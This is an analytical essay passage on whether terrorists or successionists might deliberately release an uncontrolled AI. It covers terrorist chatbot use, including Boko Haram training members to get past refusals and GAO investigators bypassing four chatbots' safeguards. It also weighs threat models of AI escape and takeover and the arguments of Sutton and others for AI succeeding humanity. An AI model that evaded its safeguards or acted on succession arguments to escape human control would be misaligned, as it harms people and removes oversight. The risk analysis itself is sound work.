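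Kallenborn and Ackerman consider all three pathways unlikely. They give no percentages and describe their comparison of the pathways as preliminary. In an interview with his university (Stone, 2023, *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*), Ackerman discussed the scenario closest to this one, in which terrorists create a malevolent AI and tell it to destroy humanity. He said this would be extremely difficult and "remains highly speculative", and that an AI with the necessary abilities might be five years away, or fifty, or might never exist. He thought spoilers were much more plausible. He said there are definitely people who would like to destroy humanity, but he was not very worried about them.

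In these terms, building a hostile AI is an existential attack, while freeing one that already has dangerous goals is a spoiler, because a laboratory has already done the hard work of building it. Ackerman finds spoilers more credible, and freeing an AI could appeal to a much wider group than people who hate humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention an actor who releases a superintelligence because he believes it shares his ideology and hopes it will put his side in charge of the world.

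Their reassurance is also limited to the end of humanity or of civilisation, and the zero applies only to superintelligence. An AI could escape control and cause serious damage for a few months without being better than people at everything, and that damage would not count as existential harm.

### The argument from numbers

Kallenborn and Ackerman concede that among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate the rest. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such people the "apocalyptic residual", meaning the actors who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. They have little effect as long as destroying civilisation is difficult. Bostrom worries that some future invention could make it easy, and then a very small residual would be enough.

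Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applied a similar argument to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Causing destruction on a huge scale takes both motive and ability, and he thinks few people have both. People who can make a biological weapon have usually spent years in training and have careers to lose, while people angry enough to want one mostly lack the skill and discipline. AI could change this by giving angry people an expert's ability.

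An invented example shows how much the separation between motive and skill reduces the risk. Suppose that 1.2 billion people use a chatbot every week and that one in ten million of them, or 120 people, wants humanity dead. Suppose also that one person in a thousand has the skills for a catastrophic attack. If skill and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.12, which gives about a one-in-nine chance that at least one exists. If skill is a hundred times rarer among people who want humanity dead, the expected number falls to 0.0012. If AI gave everyone the skill, it would rise to 120. On these figures, giving everyone the skill would raise the risk far more than any plausible change in how many people want humanity dead.

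Amodei's main example is biology, where the AI helps a person make a weapon and the person stays in control. For directed loss of control, the 120 people have to pass other tests. The table shows how many would remain after each test if the chance of passing it were one in two, one in ten or one in a hundred. All the figures are guesses, chosen only to show how the result changes with the odds.

| Still in the running after each step | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
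|---|---|---|---|
| Want humanity dead | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Prefer an uncontrolled AI | 60 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Make a sustained attempt | 30 | 1.2 | 0.012 |
| Obtain a capable model without safeguards | 15 | 0.12 | 0.00012 |
| The AI persists and defenders fail | 7.5 | 0.012 | 0.0000012 |

The last row ranges from seven or eight successes to about a one-in-a-million chance of one, and nobody has the data to tell which column is closest to the truth. The starting figure is no more certain. Every number in the table would be ten times larger if one user in a million wants humanity dead, and a hundred times smaller if one in a billion does.

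The FBI's count of people under investigation over 764 is not a good substitute for the guess, because the proportion of them who want everyone dead could be tiny. The count is 350, or about one American in a million, which would give a higher starting number. But most of what investigators describe is the abuse of children, and ISD's analysts say that members largely treat violence as entertainment.

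The steps also depend on one another. If a model that can persist becomes freely available, the third and fourth steps may become easy for everybody at once. The argument from numbers is therefore a good reason to expect that somebody will have the motive, but very weak evidence about whether that person could succeed. Kallenborn and Ackerman add that destroying humanity is much harder for one person than for several working together. A group needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies call for everyone's death. An AI agent that could do the work of several people would weaken this protection, because nobody would have to persuade it to adopt an ideology.

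### From wish to plan

Most people who say that humanity should end do nothing violent about it. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters think the planet would be better off without people, rejects violence and coercion. The Finnish writer Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation to press a button if it meant that millions of people would die. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote him for his influence on other people's ideas, not for any attack of his own. A chatbot company that searched its users' conversations for such statements would find many philosophers, teenagers and depressed people, and perhaps very occasionally someone who, like Bartkus, would carry out an attack.

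Many of those who do act do so alone, but the cases give little reason to think they are impulsive. They can carry out a long technical project, at least one small enough to do in a garage. The Columbine attackers built 99 explosive devices, according to Torres. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder with a grudge over planning rules, turned a bulldozer into an armoured vehicle before he demolished part of his town in 2004. Bartkus took about four months from the chatbot research to the bombing, and prosecutors say he had help.

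These people all chose targets close at hand. A 15-year-old in Madison, Wisconsin, wrote a manifesto titled "War Against Humanity" and then shot people at a school. A 24-year-old who wanted to hasten the end of the globalised world planned to attack the power grid of one city, Nashville. Bartkus condemned all life on Earth and bombed a clinic in the part of California where he lived.

These people may have attacked what was near because they could not reach anything bigger, in which case a more powerful tool such as AI would lead to bigger attacks, as Amodei fears. Or their grand language about humanity may have covered a personal grievance, in which case a more powerful tool would have held little interest for them. The girl in Madison seems to fit the second explanation, since ISD's analysts found that her manifesto dealt almost entirely with personal and emotional reasons. The Nashville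 plotter and Bartkus seem closer to the first. Their stated aims went far beyond their targets, and they probably chose a power grid and a clinic as the nearest available parts of what they objected to.

An uncontrolled AI would be a doubtful choice even for someone like Bartkus. It might kill people but leave billions of animals to suffer, which an efilist would regard as a failure, or it might keep people alive because they were useful to it. If AI systems can suffer, as some philosophers think possible, one that copied itself without limit could create more suffering than it ended. A promortalist who thought this through would want an AI that reliably did what he told it, at least until the job was finished, but he might not think it through.

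## Boko Haram: what terrorists have used AI for so far

Bartkus used an AI chat application to look things up while he prepared his bomb. Terrorist organisations have used AI in much the same way, but on a larger scale. The fullest account concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009 and wants to replace it with Islamic rule. One of the movement's two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), belongs to the Islamic State network.

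### What former members described

Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism, published a study of Boko Haram's use of AI in July 2026 through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. People rarely agree to talk about this, and she attributes her access to almost a decade of work on the group in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), a news report on a Maryland state website.

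The interviewees said the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Before attacks, members asked for help identifying captured military equipment, fixing weapons and making bombs more powerful. During attacks they asked about changing tactics, and afterwards about what had gone wrong. One former fighter recalled sending 200 men into battle and losing 60, and said AI had helped the group learn that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20.

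The oddest example is the group's use of a chatbot to plan a motorcycle jump. A former commander told Juelich that a trench had stopped an attack on a military base, and that the group had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film. According to the Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report, the fighters told a chatbot what motorcycles they had and how far they needed to jump. Mechanics modified the motorcycles on its advice, and the riders practised until they could mount a successful attack. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Even with the chatbot's explanation, the riders had to learn the jump by trying it. Aum's biologists had failed because they lacked the same kind of practised skill.

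Both factions set up specialist AI units behind the front line. Unit members put commanders' questions to the chatbots, turned the answers into advice, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools and had to pass their questions up.

Foreign operatives visited ISWAP several times between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and taught people to write prompts and get past refusals. When a company blocked an account, trained users moved to another. Former members of the rival faction said they had received training through different jihadist contacts. According to HSToday, all this makes the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge.

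Some interviewees said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, and some were open to using them. The Decoder quotes Juelich as saying that the group's use of AI "remains conventional" and warning that terrorists may seek AI's help with chemical and biological weapons. The group's interest in such weapons is less relevant to whether it would deliberately release a misaligned AI, because a group willing to kill thousands of its enemies does not necessarily want everyone dead. Boko Haram, like Asahara, wants people left to rule over.

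### How much the interviews can establish

Juelich does not claim to have measured how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or that any attack would have been impossible without it. Some of her interviewees were mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, so they were probably well placed to know how the group used AI. But an interviewee who remembered bombs getting bigger after his unit consulted a chatbot could not be sure that the chatbot was the reason. The bomb-makers were gaining experience over the same years, and other jihadists may also have taught them.

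Memory is less of a problem for the account of how the factions organised themselves, because people are more likely to remember correctly that they attended a training session than to judge correctly what it achieved. Members of two rival factions also gave similar accounts, which makes this part more credible.

In response, Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it builds its products to refuse dangerous requests, and OpenAI told the newspaper that it would keep strengthening its defences. Google disputed the findings, saying its experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Meta objected that the research relied on older models. xAI and DeepSeek did not respond. Actualno adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not say whether they had found and closed the accounts. The companies' logs, if they still have them, would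 be better evidence of what the chatbots answered than anyone's recollection.

Meta is right about the age of the models. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews from summer 2025 and early 2026, but the methods interviewees described mostly date from before 2025. Newer models may refuse more often, though they can also give better help when they do not. Shortly before Juelich's study came out, Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit supported by the United Nations, tested more than two dozen leading models with thousands of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. The Indian Express reports that the models fully refused only 57 per cent of the time. They declined about 80 per cent of prompts about explosives but about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons.

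### Lone plotters and the test of four chatbots

Individuals have also used AI to plan attacks. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a notable rise in such incidents during 2025. Part of the rise may be due to more people using chatbots in general, and to investigators checking suspects' chat histories more often.

Aaron Zelin of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy found that people in America and Western Europe whom the authorities suspected of backing Islamic State had asked ChatGPT about targets and methods. He told the *New York Times* that none of these inquiries had led to a successful plot. Bartkus, who had a different ideology, did carry out his attack, but he also had an alleged accomplice and a supply of chemicals.

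In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested how much help an ordinary user could get from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, describes how investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four chatbots' safeguards responded with measures such as refusals or account suspensions, but the investigators got round them with common techniques and had usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosives would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*.

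GAO acknowledges that none of the information was new. It is concerned about speed, because the chatbots helped produce in hours what might otherwise have taken weeks or months, but it did not measure the time saved. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over internet searches. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the investigation. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues included a group without AI to allow such a comparison, and the difference was much smaller than its designers had expected.

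The chatbots' work is also hard to separate from the investigators'. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO staff assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. A trained investigator can spot a bad answer and ask again, but an angry teenager may not be able to. Some answers contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that matched no scheduled event. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for its results to be statistically significant.

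The chatbots have changed since GAO tested them. It used the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

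GAO's test is most useful as evidence about how companies monitor users. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. A company this slow to notice someone planning a bombing might also be slow to notice someone trying to release an agent.

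### Whether AI has changed terrorism

Researchers disagree about how much terrorists' use of AI matters. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, describes a split between scholars who consider this use "ad hoc and experimental" and its risk overstated, and more recent researchers who think AI makes groups considerably more effective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Subrahmanian, 2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, takes a middle position, predicting that AI will lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning but will not transform terrorism overnight.

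The sceptics have good reasons. Terrorist organisations generally adopt technology cautiously, because a method that fails can kill their own people or expose the whole operation. Guns and vehicles already work, and a chatbot that helps someone choose a target faster does not give him a new kind of weapon. Actualno cites a March 2026 technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, which found that the help current models give with explosives was unclear but probably limited. The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke accept that new technology has often made terrorists more effective, but they object to the assumption that any destructive tactic it makes possible must transform terrorism or lead to mass violence.

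Juelich's interviews are strong evidence against the sceptics' claim that terrorists' use of AI is ad hoc, since Boko Haram had dedicated units, paid subscriptions and visiting trainers. The sceptics' other claim, that AI has made terrorists more efficient without changing what they do, holds up fairly well, because the group was still shooting people, bombing them and raiding bases. Juelich writes, in the version of her article reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, that the cases have not reached the threshold of mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about. She adds that incremental gains can build up into new capabilities, and that former members credited AI with an important role in teaching them to weaponise drones.

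If terrorists prefer reliable methods, that is a reason to doubt they would release an AI they could not control. An attacker cannot find out beforehand what an AI that resists shutdown will do, or reverse its release, whereas a bomb-maker can test a new mixture and return to the old one if it fails. Aum shows that a group with unusual beliefs may persist with unreliable weapons for years, but Aum was an exception.

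### The user stayed in charge

In Juelich's interviews and in GAO's test, a person chose the goal and a chatbot supplied information. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told Cybernews that "this isn't AI coming for us" and that AI was making it easier for people to do terrible things to each other. These are all cases of people misusing AI as a weapon, and none involves an attempt to release an uncontrolled AI.

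Walsh also said the results showed that "these products are not fully in the control of the companies" that run them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. He was using "control" in a different sense. The companies failed to stop a user from getting forbidden answers, but either the user or the company could have ended the conversation at any time.

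The case in which AI did the most work comes from Yemen. Homeland Security Newswire reports Juelich's remark that the Houthis, an armed movement there, used Claude Code instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Houthis still had good reason to want it to obey them, because a guided rocket is useful only if it goes where they aim it.

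Boko Haram also lacked the access needed to release a model. The interviewees described accounts and subscriptions, which let a person question a model running on the company's computers but don't give him a copy to release. DeepSeek does publish the weights of its models, but the practices the interviewees described did not depend on running a model independently.

The factions did not let lower-ranking fighters question a chatbot, which suggests that their leaders would not have wanted an uncontrolled AI anyway. They may have restricted access for secrecy, or because accounts were scarce and trained users got better answers. Whatever the reason, they treated AI as something for commanders to manage, and giving up control of it would be a large step.

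People can become emotionally attached to chatbots. Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, had confided in a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend. However, his attack was not an attempt to free the chatbot.

### What the absence of an attempt can show

These cases are too few to show that terrorists have no interest in deliberate release, even before allowing for how researchers found them. Suppose that a fraction *q* of all people who plan attacks with AI also try to release a misaligned AI, and that researchers have a random sample of 12 plots (an invented figure). The chance that the sample contains no such attempt is (1 − *q*)¹², which stays above 5 per cent until *q* reaches about 22 per cent. A dozen plots without an attempt would therefore be compatible with one plotter in five making one. Ruling out a rate of one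 in a thousand with the same confidence would take about 3,000 plots without an attempt.

The known cases are also far from a random sample. Juelich was studying an insurgency, and GAO chose a bombing and an attack on the grid before its investigators started typing. People who catalogue terrorist plots look for targets, weapons and arrests. Someone who told an AI agent to escape and watched it fail would have no victims and might never come to the attention of the police, so terrorism prosecutions could show no trace of them.

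There was also little reason to expect a serious attempt during most of this period. The methods in Juelich's study date mainly from 2023 and 2024, when no model could have survived on its own for long. A well-informed omnicidal actor would have waited, so inactivity in those years is weak evidence of what such an actor would do with a more capable system.

The record is still useful because it covers at least one organisation that had money, technical staff, foreign advisers, several years of practice with AI and no objection to killing civilians. Its members told Juelich about explosives, drones and even motorcycle stunts, and some spoke openly about mass-casualty weapons. If they had thought of releasing an AI that no one controlled, an interviewee might well have mentioned it. That none did makes it somewhat less likely that ordinary jihadist groups want to do this. It is almost no evidence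 about the people most likely to want to, who would be rarer and probably acting alone.

### People who want the machines stopped

Another group of attackers can look relevant because their grievance centres on AI. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, traces hostility to modern technology through parts of the anarchist, radical environmentalist and ecofascist movements. "Beyond Misuse", by Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, covers AI and grievance, not only how terrorists use AI. It was the April 2026 feature article in CTC Sentinel, a journal published by the counter-terrorism centre at the US military academy at West Point.

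The best-known anti-technology terrorist is Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in the United States with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. He wanted the industrial system to collapse so that people could live without it. Someone with his views who worried about AI would attack data centres, laboratories or researchers. That person would have no reason to help an AI escape, because an AI that nobody could switch off is close to the worst outcome they can imagine. Counting such people as evidence for the deliberate-release scenario would misread their motive, even if a database listed them and people who release an AI together under "AI-related terrorism".

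They could still contribute to a loss of control by accident. An arsonist who destroyed the equipment a laboratory used to monitor a dangerous system would be a spoiler in Kallenborn and Ackerman's sense, although he wanted the system destroyed. A more calculating extremist might want an AI to escape and do some damage, hoping to turn the public against the technology. This is speculation, and the plan would conflict with his own beliefs, because it requires an AI he considers uncontrollable to do only limited harm.

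## Richard Sutton's case for letting AI succeed humanity

Richard Sutton, whose talk the UK government cited in 2023, expects machines more intelligent than people to end up in charge, and thinks people should be proud of having built them. He is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, he won the Turing Award in March 2025. Nothing in his public statements suggests violence or secrecy. But he has made one of the clearest public statements of the belief that the government says might lead someone to deliberately take control away from humanity.

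### The argument for succession

Sutton recorded the talk, "AI Succession", in 2023 for a conference in Shanghai. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 340* (Clark, 2023). According to Clark, Sutton argues that people will create machines that surpass them and then take over as the main force behind progress. Clark notes that Sutton did not claim the machines would kill anyone, and that he expected our species to have a "comfortable retirement" if it managed the transition carefully. But Sutton also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that intelligent machines could quickly displace us from existence, and that we should help them and step aside once we have nothing left to contribute.

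Sutton gave his reasoning step by step in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

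Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to people augmented by AI. He had presented nearly the same four steps in Shanghai earlier that month, although Xinmin Evening News (2025) reports the conclusion more bluntly, as AI inevitably replacing humans. He is less sure when this will happen. BetaKit reports that he had earlier put the chance of something like artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly human breadth, at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

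Sutton's reasons for welcoming this outcome are separate from his reasons for predicting it. He told Patel that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building one would be a triumph for science. He also sees the change as a stage in the history of the universe, which went from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and is now producing designed things. In his view, people would understand a designed mind and could change it, whereas they can have children without understanding how intelligence works. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

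Sutton takes the same view of politics. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, he argues that people should avoid centralised control based on fear, whether they are governing AI or one another, and should seek decentralised cooperation. Xinmin Evening News reports that he drew a comparison with an economy, which he says works best when people have different goals and abilities. He sees different goals as a normal condition of trade, whereas safety researchers worry about AI systems whose goals differ from ours. In the Shanghai Municipal Government's report of the same speech, *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he says that organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI are stoking it.

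He also has a moral objection to controlling AI. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, an account of a discussion at the University of Toronto, he said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. Someone could reject all four steps of his forecast and still think it wrong to keep a thinking being captive.

### Four claims that people run together

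"AI should succeed us" can mean that succession is inevitable, permissible or desirable, or that someone ought to bring it about sooner. People often slide from one claim to the next, although a person can accept any of them without the others.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company thought nobody could now prevent superintelligence, and that once it exists, a (hopefully benevolent) AI will rule over people permanently. He said this was better than everybody dying but not the outcome he preferred, so he shouldn't be counted as a successionist just because he expects AI to take over.

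Considering AI succession permissible is also different from considering it desirable. Someone may think that people have no right to stop a superior mind from taking over and still feel sad about it. A person who finds succession desirable may do nothing about it, write essays or start a company. In principle, they could also steal a model and set it loose, which is the only one of these that would be a deliberate release.

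Sutton holds that succession is inevitable and that people should not resist it, but he is more careful about whether it is desirable. He told Patel that it could turn out well or badly, and that people should try to make the future good. As for hastening it, he does his research in the open, and he told Patel it was "a very important point" that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. By that standard, secretly releasing an AI would be wrong even if succession were good.

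### Sutton's predecessors and allies

Moravec set out much of this view in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to learn to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, at which point human culture could carry on without human biology. He called the machines our children and expected people eventually to fade away like aged parents. He also thought societies had little choice about building them, because any that refused would lose out to competitors. But he suggested that individuals could take part by transferring their minds into machines.

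Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains in hardware, was much less serene. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that people would divide over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects (artificial intellects). "Cosmists" would want to build them as the next stage of evolution, and "Terrans" would oppose them as a danger to humanity. He expected, but did not advocate, a war that would kill billions of people. The Terrans would strike first to save humanity, because they could not risk waiting until the machines existed. De Garis sided with the Cosmists, with a good deal of anguish, and said he wanted to start a debate before it was too late.

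Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, is closer to Sutton in attitude. In talks and interviews he has described humanity as a stepping stone on the universe's path towards greater complexity. He expects advanced AIs to spread through space, where most of the resources are, and to be interested mainly in one another. On this view, people may survive because the machines have little reason to bother with them. His prediction about the AIs' goals could easily be wrong in the early years, when the machines would still need land and electricity on Earth.

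The best-known remarks in favour of succession come from other people's recollections of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page, at a party in 2015, called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports Elon Musk's sworn testimony that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived. Page then supposedly called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans.

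Musk was testifying in his own lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that he traced the whole story of OpenAI back to this insult, so making Page sound alarming helped his case. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the court dismissed his claims, but the dismissal doesn't settle what Page said at a party eleven years earlier. Tegmark's recollection supports the view that Page found succession desirable, but only Musk says that Page accepted the death of everyone.

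Effective accelerationism (e/acc) turned a similar outlook into a movement in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, describes it as a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). He has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not favour cells over chips as the basis for intelligence. This indifference to biology differs from wanting people dead, but it gives people little protection if they get in the way. Verdon advises developing AI as fast as possible, and his company is trying to build very efficient computers. People also use the label loosely. The head of a startup investment firm put "e/acc" in his social media profile, which shows that he likes fast technological progress but not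 that he wants a successor species.

The British philosopher Nick Land represents an older and much bleaker accelerationism. He treats capitalism as a process that leads to human extinction and an artificial superintelligence, according to Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), a hostile summary of an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê. Lê stresses that Land's ideas differ radically from those of today's accelerationists. Land expects capitalism to produce this outcome by itself, so in his theory nobody in particular has to bring it about.

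Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has the most demanding version of this argument. The Center for Genetics and Society gives his definition of a "worthy successor" as an AI so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide where life goes next. In the Vox article, he compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He thinks that if AI could carry the flame further, and have kinds of experience that people cannot imagine, we should let it. An AI without consciousness would not qualify.

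The table compares their positions, using other people's accounts for Page.

| | Inevitable? | Permissible? | Desirable? | How to bring it about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Yes | Yes | It can be, but may go badly | Open research, voluntary change |
| Moravec | Nearly, because of competition | Yes | Yes | Robotics research |
| De Garis | No, opponents may win a war | He is torn | On balance, yes | Public debate first |
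| Schmidhuber | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI research |
| Page | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Verdon | The universe tends towards it | Yes | Yes, if intelligence spreads | Build AI as fast as possible |
| Faggella | Not his main claim | If the successor is worthy | If the successor is worthy | Debate what "worthy" means |
| Teslo's AI company employee | Yes | Not reported | No | Not reported |

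None of them is on record as proposing to release an AI secretly.

### Whether succession is inevitable, and what would follow

Sutton's forecast is less certain than he makes it sound. If each of its four steps had a 90 per cent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were right, the conclusion would have about a 66 per cent chance of being right (0.9⁴).

The first step is true, but it isn't enough to support his conclusion. Countries can agree to restrain a technology without agreeing on how to run the world. Many have banned the cloning of human babies without a world government forcing them to, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. AI is harder to restrain because it makes so much money and brings military power. Sutton can also fairly reply that a ban on AI would have to hold for ever, because it would fail the first time anyone succeeded in building it.

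The fourth step could refer to differences in intelligence among people or between species. Among people, the most intelligent do not reliably become the most powerful, and few physicists run countries. Between species, the gap in intelligence has mattered enormously, which is why humans can keep chimpanzees in zoos. Sutton's argument requires the gap between superintelligence and humans to resemble the gap between species, and it may. But his conclusion also allows for augmented humans, so someone who accepts every step could still work towards a world run by people with better brains rather than one in which people have no say.

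Even if AI is certain to take over one day, resisting it is not necessarily wrong. Doctors treat patients even though everyone eventually dies. Resistance might delay the change by a century or influence which kind of AI takes over, and both matter to the people alive at the time. Sutton replies, in his conversation with Patel, that people should avoid feeling entitled just because they were here first. He thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one way, since others will want something different and the two sides will fight. He would rather people worked on goals close to home, such as their families.

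This is a reasonable warning against utopian planning, but it applies much more strongly to anyone who would secretly release an uncontrollable AI. That person would be deciding the future of eight billion people without asking them, while a government that regulates AI at least has to answer to voters or rivals.

### Whether a successor would be worth having

Successionists often move from the claim that AI will be more intelligent than people to the claim that it will matter more. David Shapiro, who used to believe this, presents the case fairly in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). He writes that nothing about people is physically special and that a machine could redesign every part of itself, so there is no scientific reason why humans must always be superior. He accepts this but still rejects replacement. The argument shows that machines could become more capable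 than people, but it gives no reason to think that a more capable being has a stronger claim to exist. Hardly anyone reasons this way about people, for example by giving a hospital's last bed to the patient with the higher IQ.

Page reportedly replied that preferring humans is speciesism, a word the philosopher Peter Singer made famous in defending animals. Singer argued that a creature's suffering counts whatever its species or intelligence. This principle could protect a conscious AI from cruelty, but it also protects people from a more intelligent AI, for the same reason that it protects pigs from people. Anyone who would accept the death of every human as long as AI survives is still favouring one group over another.

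Sutton's appeal to the point of view of the universe has a similar problem. The Vox article objects that things can only be valuable to someone, and the universe is not a someone. If it has no preferences, it does not prefer designed minds to evolved ones. Successionists can answer that people who judge only by human interests are biased in their own favour, and Faggella mocks the idea of tying morality forever to "23 chromosomes". He is right that a good future could include minds very different from ours, but people can accept that and still object to being replaced by them.

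The objection most relevant to deliberate release follows from successionists' own reasoning. If a successor is worth having because of its experiences, wisdom or achievements, it matters a great deal which AI takes over, and a misaligned AI may have none of these qualities. The AI in Kallenborn and Ackerman's example, which seizes the world's resources to calculate digits of pi, might be extremely intelligent and feel nothing. If so, its takeover would destroy what Faggella himself wants a successor to carry on.

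Sutton is less choosy about a successor's values. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. He added that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents. Patel had already pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that people would be right to worry about handing power to a generation of them. Sutton did not really answer this. If there are no shared values for judging a successor, it can't be called an improvement any more than it can be called bad, and humanity needs no further justification for wanting to stay alive.

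The cosmic scale that successionists appeal to also weakens the case for hurrying. Suppose a worthy successor would flourish for a billion years. Waiting ten years to check its worthiness would give up one part in a hundred million of that future. If the check improved the odds of getting a worthy successor by even a ten-thousandth, the gain would far exceed the loss from waiting. Nick Bostrom made a similar point about settling space in 2003, arguing that safety matters vastly more than speed when so much is at stake. A successionist can avoid this conclusion only by arguing that waiting might permanently remove the chance of succession.

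### Who believes this now

In June 2025 Faggella held a symposium on the worthy successor for AI researchers, philosophers and technologists in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to the report that the Center for Genetics and Society carries. He held another that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's reporter, who attended on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers, writes that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence US policy on AI.

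Attending such an event does not prove agreement. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should remain a tool. But some guests left little doubt that they agreed. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it was all right if humans did not survive, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then control its own evolution, and accepted that only some people would make it through.

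The researcher is the most relevant person in this literature because he says he can accept human extinction and works at a company that builds advanced AI, perhaps with some access to it. Nothing in the article suggests that he planned to do anything beyond his job. He also explained his reasons to a journalist at a party, which would be unwise for someone plotting a secret release.

Nobody knows how many people share Sutton's view. Vox says it is not a fringe view. But Faggella told Carson that they were in "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with Carson, which suggests that even Faggella, the organiser, thinks he is in a small minority. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, says that few people hold the belief but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Shapiro calls them a growing but still small chorus.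 These are all impressions from people who move in the same circles as the believers and so may meet more of them than most people do.

The closest survey evidence is Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a poll of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025. It found that 69 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans and 25 per cent were not concerned at all. Most of the unconcerned probably think that it won't happen, and the pollsters did not ask whether anyone would welcome it, so this group should not be counted as successionists. A useful survey would ask people who work at AI companies about each of the four claims separately, and would promise them anonymity.

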